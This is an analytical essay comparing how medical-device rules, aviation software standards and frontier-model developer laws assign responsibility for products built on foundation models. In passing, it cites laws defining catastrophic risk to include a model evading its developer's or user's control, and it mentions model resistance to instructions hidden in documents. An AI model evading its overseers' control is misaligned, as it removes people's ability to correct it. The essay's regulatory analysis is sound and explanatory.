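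The FDA may already have cleared a product of roughly this design. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, reports that the agency cleared UpDoc, a narrow, clinician-supervised product, in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". However, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device, and MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The disagreement may be about definitions. The FDA calls a device generative only if generative methods are integral to its output or functionality, and UpDoc might not qualify if a fixed protocol makes its decisions.

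The main advantage of this regime over the purchasing exemptions is how it handles missing evidence. When a supplier will not explain how it built a component, the device maker has to find other evidence, redesign the device or give up the component, whereas a federal agency can buy an exempt product without the explanation. The drawback is that a device maker may have to abandon a model that would have worked well if it cannot show why the model works.

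### Master files

The FDA has partly solved the problem of commercial secrecy. A supplier that does not want to show device makers how it built its software can send the details to the agency in a confidential master file. A device maker may then cite the file in its own application, with the supplier's permission, and the FDA's reviewers read it.

A master file addresses the objection that no supplier would hand its secrets to a customer, but it leaves the manufacturer answering for a component based on evidence that the FDA has seen but it has not. If the file described a weakness with rare heart conditions, the chest-pain app's maker could not design around it unless the developer or the FDA told it. A master file therefore helps the FDA decide whether to accept the device more than it helps the maker improve it.

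The supplier also decides whether to write the file. A company that sells specialised software to device makers has an obvious reason to do so, but a developer whose model has hundreds of millions of other users has much less reason.

### What the FDA's advisers said in 2024

The FDA asked outside advisers about this problem in November 2024, at the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee. One question concerned devices that send queries to consumer AI services that are not themselves medical devices. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee wanted applications to describe the foundation model behind a device, including its guardrails, its known or potential failures and whether it was "locked" or could change. The committee suggested a standard data sheet or model card for some of this information.

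The advisers also wanted figures on repeatability, errors and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They recognised that a device maker might struggle to supply such evidence when another company owned the model, and asked for information on the training data "to the extent possible". The committee said it was important to find ways to mitigate the uncertainty when a maker could not find out what was in the model. A plan for monitoring the device after sale would matter more in those cases.

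This advice is compatible with the 2023 guidance, which also lets controls make up for some missing assurance. But under the guidance, a maker may have to do without a component it cannot vouch for, whereas the committee looked for ways to use the component anyway. The committee also discussed validation at each site and a responsibility that manufacturers share with health systems and health care professionals. This is sensible, since a device may perform differently in another hospital, but it weakens the claim that one company answers for everything. A hospital may do little checking if it knows the maker is responsible, while the maker may do less testing if it expects each hospital to validate the device.

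### The 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that the paper proposes no change of policy, sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. The law firm Covington warns in a client alert, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

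The paper sets out a possible framework for assessing a function's risk on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on this axis: a function may give information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease; direct an action, such as by strongly recommending that someone seek emergency care; act under a clinician's supervision; or act alone. The second axis is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat therefore carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with a similar amount of supervision.

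The chest-pain app would rank high for a product that only gives information, and telling users to talk to their doctor would not necessarily lower its ranking. Neither axis accounts for whether the underlying model is commercial, popular or unmodified. The framework is still vague on the details a maker would most want. Covington points out that the FDA does not say how much testing each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing legal classes of device.

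**What to test.** The evaluation would cover "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", in the paper's words as quoted by Innolitics, and not the foundation model alone. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, thinks a model's own benchmark results would probably not be enough, because the configuration, workflow and user interface also affect how the device performs. Under this approach, a device maker could not rely on having left the model's weights unchanged.

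The evaluation would have two stages. The first, benchmarking, would use standard tests outside the clinic to check, for example, whether the device recognises an emergency, expresses uncertainty and performs equally well for different groups of patients. The second, clinical confirmation, would test the device in real or realistic conditions, such as a shadow deployment, in which it runs in a working clinic but its outputs do not affect anyone's care. The paper does not suggest that every device would need a full clinical study.

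Adrienne Lenz, a device-regulation specialist, sees these stages as essentially verification and validation under new names. Her more serious objection, in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), is that the FDA has not discussed how makers should write the requirements that set the pass marks. A benchmark can show that the chest-pain app catches 97% of simulated heart attacks, but someone still has to decide whether 97% is enough, and on what basis.

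**Master files for foundation models.** The FDA asks whether developers should be able to file confidential information about their models voluntarily. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what such a file might contain, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results on health-related benchmarks and commitments about updates. One file could serve many device makers, so they would not have to try to reproduce information they do not have. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its device is safe and effective.

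The difficulty is getting developers to take part. The paper refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks some developers might use disclosure to stand out from competitors. That may work for developers that want the medical market, but the FDA has little direct authority over those that don't, because foundation models are generally not intended as medical devices. If a developer declines, the app's maker still faces the 2023 guidance, which calls for an assurance the maker cannot give.

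**Updates by the model's supplier.** The FDA also asks how makers should detect and evaluate changes to a model that another company controls. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for handling changes in general, from a record in the maker's own quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Between these is a predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes certain changes in advance so that it can make them later without a new application. Such a plan suits changes that the maker designs itself, but it is hard to write for an update that the model's developer has not yet planned.

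Lenz points to a related gap in the rules on manufacturers' quality systems. Manufacturers must verify a device again after a design change, but a device built on a generative model may drift without any distinct change that would trigger this duty. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate contracts that provide for fixed model versions and notice of changes. In 2024, it also suggested to the FDA that manufacturers rerun a performance test every night to detect unannounced changes to a supplier's model.

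A nightly test would catch a large change quickly but could miss a small one. Suppose the app gets 2% of cases wrong and the maker tests it on 500 new cases each night. The maker would expect ten errors a night, or fifteen if an update raised the error rate to 3%. But even without an update, chance would produce fifteen or more errors about one night in twelve. Combining a week's results would show the difference clearly, but patients would have been using the worse version all that week.

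### Disagreements in the comments

Comments on the discussion paper were due on October 19, 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that people and organisations had submitted more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. That agrees with the FDA's long-standing principle if the technology company is the device's manufacturer. The groups' position is less clear when one company makes the app and another trains the model, since each is better equipped to evaluate a different part. The FDA has left some room for sharing the work by asking in the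 discussion paper how manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals should divide the monitoring after a device goes on sale. Smaller hospitals may not have the staff to do much of it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, supports the two axes but wants limits on their use. It argues that the FDA should first decide whether a function is legally a device at all, and should not let the grid become an unofficial classification system. It also wants clear criteria and worked examples, so that similar products from different makers are not placed differently on the grid. It objects to treating every patient-facing function as riskier, since a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is very different from one that tells a patient to change a dose today. This last point is a good one, and the FDA could accept it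 and keep the framework, because the second axis already measures the harm from a wrong output.

A harder disagreement is over what a test can establish. The FDA borrowed its approach from the assessment of doctors, who are not tested on every case they might meet. The Chamber rejects broad claims of "competency" and prefers to test the specific tasks a device should perform. The Chamber's approach seems better for the chest-pain app, because the maker can list the tasks. No list would be long enough for an assistant that answers any clinical question, so the FDA would have to test a sample of its abilities and infer the rest. That inference is less reliable for a model than for a doctor, because a model can pass a difficult exam and still fail at something any medical graduate could do.

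The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one population, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to device makers, who would save money before launch, but its argument is reasonable for software that keeps changing. The objection is that monitoring finds a fatal error only after the device has made it. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to go through with it.

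### Software that is not a device, and hospitals that are not manufacturers

All of this applies only to medical devices. Software counts as one if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a think tank, a tool that only transcribes clinical notes would probably fall outside the FDA's oversight. If the same tool also suggested a diagnosis, the FDA could regulate that function. Scheduling and billing software is usually outside the FDA's oversight too.

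The law also excludes some software that supports a professional's decision. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA considers, among other things, whether the software supports a clinician's judgment without replacing it and whether the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A conversation that starts with general information can fall outside this exclusion if it ends with an instruction. The discussion paper does not specify which generative functions are devices, so a company may not know whether any of the guidance applies to its product.

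When software falls outside the definition of a medical device, the FDA's rules don't require a risk file, a test of the exact version or a review of the supplier's methods. Such software could still do serious harm, for example if a summariser left an allergy out of a patient's notes.

The other limit is that the duty depends on there being a device manufacturer. When a hospital buys the chest-pain app, the manufacturer has assessed it and the FDA has reviewed the evidence. But if the hospital buys a general chatbot subscription and its doctors start asking about drug doses, there may be no device manufacturer. The law firm Hall Render recommends that organisations in this position consider local validation, training and incident reporting, but these are not conditions of using the product.

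The benefits agency is in much the same position as this hospital. The FDA's rules do not apply to its assistant, because it reads medical records to help decide claims, not to diagnose or treat anyone.

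## The case for giving no credit for being commercial: aircraft software

Aircraft makers also get no relief for buying commercial software. A company that builds a cockpit display on a commercial operating system has to meet the same objectives for that system as for code its own engineers wrote. The rationale is that a failure does the same harm no matter who wrote the software or how many copies they sold.

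The objectives come from DO-178C, a standard that the US industry body RTCA published in 2011. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, accepts DO-178C as one way to show that software meets the safety regulations. The applicant (the company seeking approval) may propose another way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same approach, and its *AMC 20-115D* (2017) requires that an alternative be equally safe and that EASA approve it for the particular product.

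### How severity sets the amount of evidence

Engineers start by asking what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The worst plausible outcome sets the software's level, which determines how many of DO-178C's objectives apply.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and conditions |
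| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

Each objective is a result that the applicant must back with evidence, for example that the source code conforms to the coding standard. Independence means that someone other than the author checks the work.

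The last column, which follows Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, shows how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Suppose an engine's thrust reverser should deploy only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. One test in which both are true runs every statement, which is enough for Level C. Level B also requires a test in which the reverser stays shut, perhaps because the throttle is up. Software that always read the wheels as "on the ground" would pass both tests. Level A requires tests showing that each condition separately affects the result, so engineers must also test with the throttle at idle and the wheels in the air, which would expose the fault.

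### Buying the software does not change the objectives

In *Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Avionics Software Study*, a survey for the FAA, Krodel (2001) found that applicants had to treat commercial software much like software written for the aircraft. The study used DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, but the principle has not changed. Under *DO-248C*, a companion volume that explains the standard, a commercial product that the customer has to alter counts as "previously developed software", but the objectives remain the same. The word "unmodified" therefore makes little difference here, although it matters a great deal in federal purchasing.

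When a company reuses software that the FAA has already approved, the FAA lets the original approval carry over to the new installation if nobody has changed the software, its record in use is acceptable and its level is high enough for the new use. This credit comes from the earlier assessment, so a product with millions of users but no such assessment would not get it.

### Filling gaps in the supplier's records

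Most commercial products fall short because of missing records. A company that developed an operating system for factory machines may never have written detailed requirements, or may not want to share them. Krodel found that vendors were reluctant to help avionics companies because they expected little return. The vendors were more willing to help makers of medical devices, who sold more units at higher mark-ups.

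If the vendor cooperates, the applicant can ask for the missing documents or have them written. Otherwise, engineers can reverse-engineer the product, working back from the code to its design and requirements. Some operating system vendors did this with their own products. Krodel warns that reverse engineering can take as much effort as writing new software and that the reconstruction may contain errors. Requirements derived from the code will also describe its mistakes as intended behavior.

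Applicants can also limit what the product can do. One vendor let applications reserve memory only at start-up, so that they could not run out unpredictably later. The applicant must then verify that such restrictions hold. Partitioning gives each program its own memory and processor time so that a fault in one cannot disturb another. Another option is a "safety bag", a monitor on a separate computer that returns the system to a safe state if the main software goes wrong.

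Krodel concluded that few, if any, of these methods would be enough alone. Krodel also discussed service history, a record of past operation, as supporting evidence.

### Windows NT in a small aircraft

One company in Krodel's survey had certified a product for small aircraft that ran on Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for offices. The product was Level D, and partitioning separated it from a Level C application. The company had sold more than 200 units, which had been in operation for over three years. Microsoft took no part in the certification and gave the company no requirements, design documents or code. The company relied mainly on a scheme to protect the data that passed through Windows.

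The company did believe that Windows NT's huge number of users had exposed most of its problems. It used this argument informally when judging whether the product was ready, but not for certification. It also stayed on Service Pack 4 for several years, and planned to study Microsoft's list of changes before accepting any upgrade. To reach a higher level, it expected to need Microsoft's development data after all.

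Another company used RTXC, a small commercial operating system, in a Level D product, though it had only the user manual and the compiled code. It used selected functions and tested them against the manual. When its engineers worried that two tasks with equal priority might run in the same time slice, they gave every task a different priority. The maker of a medical device might also avoid a suspected problem this way, without seeing the component's source code.

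Krodel's findings became less favourable to commercial products as the level rose:

- **Level D:** Many typical products could meet the objectives. The most important task was to show that the partitions held, so that a Level D fault could not reach more critical software.
- **Level C:** Commercial products became harder to use but still feasible. Applicants had to show that tests ran every statement and had to account for how parts of the program passed data and control to each other, often by reverse engineering.
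- **Level B:** Krodel found little evidence that typical products could comply. DO-178B had 65 objectives at this level, and 15 of them required independence.
- **Level A:** Typical products did not comply. Many vendors had not even heard of the test that checks each condition's separate effect, and 25 of the 66 objectives required independence.

These findings come from a year of interviews and document searches, and they are 25 years old. Several vendors were already preparing operating systems with the records that Level A requires, and such products are now on sale. The study shows how hard it is to add the evidence afterwards to a product built for another market.

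Sales claims can also be misleading. Vendors told Krodel that their software was "FAA certified", or that it met DO-178B because it had flown, even though it had flown only at Level D.

Aviation software standards include one concession that helps commercial products. In 1999 the FAA excused previously developed Level D software from some objectives on detailed requirements and source code. DO-178C later dropped those objectives for all Level D software. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, says the main benefit was easier use of commercial software at that level, because vendors often keep their source code private. But custom software gets the same relief, because the relief is based on how little harm a failure could do.

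### When a tool needs qualification

Engineers also buy software that never flies, such as programs that generate or check code. Whether these tools need qualification depends on whether anyone relies on them. According to *DO-330 Introduction*, from the training firm AFuzion, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires, unless someone verifies its output. DO-330 is the separate standard for qualifying tools.

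DO-178C has three criteria for how much harm a tool's error could do. Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software and could therefore introduce a fault. Criterion 3 covers a tool that could only fail to detect a fault, such as a program that checks code against a style standard. Criterion 2 covers a checking tool whose results the team also uses to justify cutting back another process. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, gives the example of a team that tests a design model thoroughly and then does less checking of the code generated from it.

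The criterion and the software's level together give one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| Software level | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces other checks | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

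Qualification always applies to a particular use of a tool. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that the user states what the tool must do, installs it in the real working environment and confirms there that it meets the need, while the developer designs and tests it. A certificate from the developer therefore cannot replace the user's work.

### Two uses of an AI coding assistant

Suppose an engineer asks an AI coding assistant to write the thrust-reverser software. Colleagues then review the code against the design, test it against the requirements and measure how much of it the tests exercise, as they would for code from a new recruit. They have verified all of the assistant's output, so the assistant needs no qualification, however little they know about its training.

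This rule is generous for AI, and sensible as long as the output is actually checked. An assistant can produce code much faster than people can review it, and reviewers may start to skim when the code is usually right. If the team skipped a required review because the assistant was reliable, criterion 1 would apply. For Level A software, the assistant would then need TQL-1, which Rapita Systems describes as nearly as rigorous as the requirements for Level A software itself.

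In the second case, people write the code, but the assistant designs the tests in place of engineers, and nobody reviews those tests. A poor test can miss a fault but cannot introduce one into the aircraft. If the team claims only that the tests are sound, criterion 3 and TQL-5 seem to apply. Pothon's example of that criterion is a similar tool that turns test cases into test procedures. If the team also uses the passing tests to justify reviewing less of the code, criterion 2 applies, and the assistant needs TQL-4 for Level A or B software. If engineers check every test against the requirements, the assistant again needs no qualification.

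TQL-5 might be possible for a language model, because it does not depend on the supplier's development records. The team could require the assistant to write tests just below, at and just above every numerical limit, then check that it does so on a large set of requirements. But the assistant may write different tests when asked again, and the team would have to reassess it after an update by its developer. TQL-4 looks unachievable, because it requires a description of every function in the tool and more detail on its architecture. Pothon notes that a team without those records can still qualify a tool at TQL-5 if the team claims less credit for the tool, which here would mean going back to a full code review.

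It may be possible to avoid qualifying the complicated tool by qualifying only a small, separate program that checks its output. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017), a report for NASA, investigates whether this could work for tools that try to prove mathematically that a design has some property. The tool would output its proof for the checker to verify. An AI assistant could write proofs for the same kind of checker. This would help only with properties that someone can state exactly, and a person would still have to decide whether those properties were the right ones.

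### Reusing a component's evidence

Ten avionics companies would waste effort if each reconstructed the records of the same operating system. But an operating system cannot get its own FAA approval because the FAA approves functions and equipment, as a Honeywell manager explained in Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005). The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), a circular known as AC 20-148 that is still in force, lets a supplier prepare the evidence once and pass it to each integrator.

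| Subject | What the supplier hands over | What the integrator must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | A claim of full, partial or no credit for each one, with the work that remains | That it has finished the remaining work |
| Assumptions | The conditions behind each claim, such as the same compiler and settings | That its own project meets them |
| Tests | Test cases, procedures and results | That the component works with the other software on the actual hardware, within limits on time and memory |
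| Known faults | Open problem reports and their possible effects on safety | That none of them matters in this system |
| Installation | Interfaces, procedures and limitations | That its design respects them |

The supplier can keep its source code and design in escrow if everyone agrees, but the FAA must be able to inspect them. This resembles the FDA's master file for medical devices, except that the integrator also receives the assumptions, limitations and open faults, and so can design around a weakness. Car makers document assumptions in a related way.

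The FAA accepts a component only after approving a first product that uses it. Later integrators can then reuse the component unchanged within its stated limits, and the FAA does not review the supplier's records again unless a new concern arises. But under the circular, acceptance in one project is not approval in any other. Each integrator has to examine safety and performance in its own system, check for problems that have come up in service, and report new ones to the supplier and the FAA.

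Suppliers use this route commercially. DDC-I sells such operating systems, and its *Safety Critical Software Whitepaper Summary* (2026) presents reusable evidence as a reason to buy them. These products are commercial and widely available, but they have a market because their suppliers did the work that the standard requires.

### What fails with a neural network

A neural network's program can be short and simple. It multiplies and adds numbers, and engineers can review and test it as usual. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, which are learned in training, not written by a person.

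DO-178C relies on tracing the aircraft's requirements down to the code, so that an engineer can explain why any line is there. No one can do that for a single weight in a neural network. Coverage tests also become much less informative, because a conventional program takes different paths in different situations, whereas one image may run nearly every statement in a network that identifies runways. A team could reach full coverage and still know almost nothing about how the network performs in fog.

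Treating the weights as data would be impractical under DO-178C's rules for data files that change how a program behaves. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), the requirements for such a file should describe its elements and, where applicable, give the value of each one. Pothon adds that the applicant must show that each value is correct, not just that it falls within its permitted range. An applicant could do this for a table of engine limits but has no realistic way to do it for millions of weights.

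A general-purpose model poses a further problem because aviation engineers try to remove or disable functions that the aircraft does not need. A model that can read a checklist aloud can also give bad advice about icing, and engineers cannot delete that ability as they would an unused module.

Partitions and monitors can still help. Conventional software could compare the runway network's position estimate with readings from other instruments and discard it if they disagreed. This works when a simple check can detect a dangerous answer. A monitor would be much harder to build for a model that gives pilots open-ended advice.

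### Where the regulators stand

The methods that the FAA and EASA accept were not written for trained components. Both agencies recognise supplements to DO-178C on model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods, but there is none on machine learning. The FAA's *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware* lists no circular with a title on the subject either. An applicant can propose another method, but has to persuade the regulator that it is as safe.

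Both agencies have published plans for AI. The FAA's July 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours starting with lower-risk uses. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation. A hosted model that its developer can update at any time would be hard to treat as fixed.

EASA has gone further in describing what could replace the missing chain of requirements. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets out "learning assurance", in which the applicant defines the conditions the system will operate in, shows that the training and test data represent them, and tests how well the trained model copes with new cases. In November 2025 the agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness and invited comments into early 2026. Learning assurance suits a company that trains a small network for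 one task, but it is much harder to apply to a foundation model, because the integrator did not choose the training data and usually cannot see it.

### Whether this rigour suits only slow, costly products

Critics can fairly say that aircraft stay in service for decades and sell for enough to cover years of paperwork, while most AI products do neither. Jama Software notes that the Level A coverage tests can be expensive when the logic is complex, and Krodel found one large aircraft manufacturer that avoided commercial software altogether in the systems it developed itself.

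But the cost depends on the level, and software whose failure would not affect safety has no objectives to meet. Krodel describes a space shuttle laboratory experiment that posed no risk to the astronauts. Its team accepted 97% reliability instead of the usual 99.9%, used commercial components and expected to save about half the cost. An agency that handles benefit claims could sort its uses of AI in the same way. Drafting a press release would need almost no evidence, while summarising a claimant's medical file would need a good deal, even if staff used the same subscription for both.

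The objection about speed is stronger. The company with the Windows NT product could keep using one version for years, but a model's developer may withdraw a version sooner, and its replacement may be much better. Reusable tests would shorten the wait for the replacement but would not provide the design evidence that Levels A and B require.

At those levels, the standard effectively excludes foundation models until someone finds another convincing way to show that they are safe. That is easy to accept for flight controls, because conventional software already does the job well. It would be harder to accept for a task that people do badly without help, because their mistakes would continue.

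## The case for placing the duty on the model's developer

Companies that build on a hosted model struggle to meet medical and aviation rules largely because the developer holds the evidence those rules require. One response is to place the duty on the developer as well. The developer would examine the model, publish the results and be accountable for them, and everyone downstream would have less to prove.

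### What only the developer can examine

Outsiders can question a model and read its answers, but they usually cannot see its training data or weights. Suppose a model scores 95% on a public test of reading medical records. If the test's questions and answers were also in the training data, the model may have memorised them, which is hard to tell without access to that data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed the overlap between training and test data. The developer can also test a model with its safeguards switched off. A customer who asks for nerve-agent instructions should get a refusal, which does not show what the model would tell someone who bypassed the safeguards.

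The developer can also test a model once so that its customers don't have to repeat the same tests. Few customers employ anyone who could judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work, and it would be unwise to have thousands of them trying to find out.

The argument is strongest for hazards that exist before anyone configures the model. A model that can help someone build a weapon or break into a power company's network has that ability no matter who its customers are. An agency that uses the model can restrict its own staff but not a stranger with another account. It also has little reason to pay for tests that mainly protect people it will never deal with.

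These arguments support examining the model at the developer's premises, but not necessarily letting the developer evaluate its own model. An outside examiner with the same access could do the work and would have less to lose from a bad result.

California's legislature relied on similar reasoning when it passed SB 53. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it accepted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. It limited the law to the most advanced models to avoid burdening smaller companies.

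### What current law requires

California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws of nearly the same design. All three define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting any later training by its developer. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It becomes a "large" frontier developer, with more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

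The European Union's AI Act also applies to much smaller general-purpose models. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

| Law | Whom it covers | What the developer must produce | What a deployer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers | A report on each new model and reports of serious incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | The public framework and model reports |
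| New York RAISE Act, in effect from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California; large developers also file a statement of ownership and contacts | The public framework and model reports |
| Illinois SB 315, in effect from January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Frontier developers | As in New York; large developers also commission a yearly audit | The public framework and model reports, an audit summary and a redacted audit report |
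| EU AI Act, Article 53, in application since August 2, 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation, information for integrators, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content | The public summary; the information for integrators only if it builds its own system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, in application since August 2, 2025 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Model evaluations, measures against systemic risks, incident reports and adequate cybersecurity | Nothing directly |

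The state laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. If an assistant dropped a specialist's letter from every benefit claim in the country, the harm would not meet this definition, no matter how many people lost their income.

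A large developer's framework must explain, among other things, how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer sets its own thresholds. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. But a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In New York and Illinois, the maximum rises to $3 million after the first violation.

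Developers must report critical safety incidents to state officials within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. Officials may share them with other government bodies, but none of the laws gives a deployer the right to know that a model it uses was involved. The deployer may have to rely on anonymised yearly summaries, which are due to begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

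New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and replaced it with one much closer to California's law, so older accounts of the act can mislead.

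Illinois has gone furthest in checking what developers publish. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer's auditor must have access to unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage of qualified auditors at first, since financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

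Of these laws, only the EU AI Act requires developers to document their models for the companies that build on them. Under Article 53, developers must give information on a model's capabilities and limitations to any company that intends to integrate the model into its own AI system. A European benefits agency would receive this information if it built its own assistant, but not if it bought a finished one. The article exempts developers of free and open-source models from this duty, unless the model has systemic risk.

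Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that these duties have applied since August 2, 2025 to models that went on the market on or after that date, but that the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. A recent amendment, known as the Omnibus, did not change either date. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which apply to integrators and deployers, to December 2027 or August 2028, as the National Law Review reported. Until then, the AI Act requires more of the company that trained a model than of an agency that uses it to decide claims.

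The Omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for overseeing AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). One regulator can therefore examine both the model and the product, which should help with a developer's own chatbot but does not help with an assistant that a separate software firm built.

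### What a deployer can learn from a system card

A system card, like a model card, describes a model and its test results. All three state laws let developers include the required model report in either. The required contents are modest, and many developers add results on matters such as invented facts, bias and resistance to manipulation. A safety framework, by contrast, describes the company's procedures for all its frontier models and need not give results for any of them.

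Some parts of these documents would be much more useful than others to the benefits agency as it decides whether to use an assistant on claimants' medical files.

| Published information | Do the state laws require it? | Use to the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and restrictions | Yes | High: they may rule out the planned use |
| Supported languages | Yes | High: files in other languages need extra tests or a different tool |
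| Results of catastrophic-risk assessments | From large developers, in summary | Low: they concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Extent of outside evaluation | From large developers, for catastrophic risk | Low: it supports the results above, not the quality of summaries |
| Rates of invented facts or of errors on long documents | No | Medium: they suggest what to test |
| Resistance to instructions hidden in documents | No | Medium: claim files contain documents from outsiders |
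| How the developer decides that a changed model needs a new report | From large developers, in the framework | Medium: it shows which updates may arrive without one |
| Security of unreleased weights | From large developers, in the framework | Low: it does not affect the accuracy of a summary |

The intended uses and restrictions are the easiest to apply, but they are more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. If the restrictions forbid automated decisions about welfare, the agency should reconsider its plan. But if the intended uses include "summarising documents", the agency still does not know whether the model can summarise a 300-page file of scanned letters.

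The results on invented facts look more relevant, but the law does less to ensure that they are accurate. The state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. They do not cover a claim that the model seldom makes things up, although consumer-protection or contract law might. The Illinois audit may not test such a claim either. Wan and colleagues also found that companies often gave too little detail about their evaluations for outsiders to repeat them.

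The laws require a new report for a new or "substantially modified" model, and the developer's framework must describe how it decides which modifications are substantial. An agency that reads this description may learn that a change in the model's style, or in how it handles long files, would not lead to a new report. It would then know that the model may have changed even if no new report has appeared.

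### The use that the developer cannot see

A developer may examine its model thoroughly and still never learn that an agency is using it on disability files. Reed and colleagues argue that putting the whole burden on any one organisation in the chain makes it liable for things it doesn't know about or control. They would keep the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible and make each of the others responsible for a share of the risk, based on what it contributed, knew and could have prevented.

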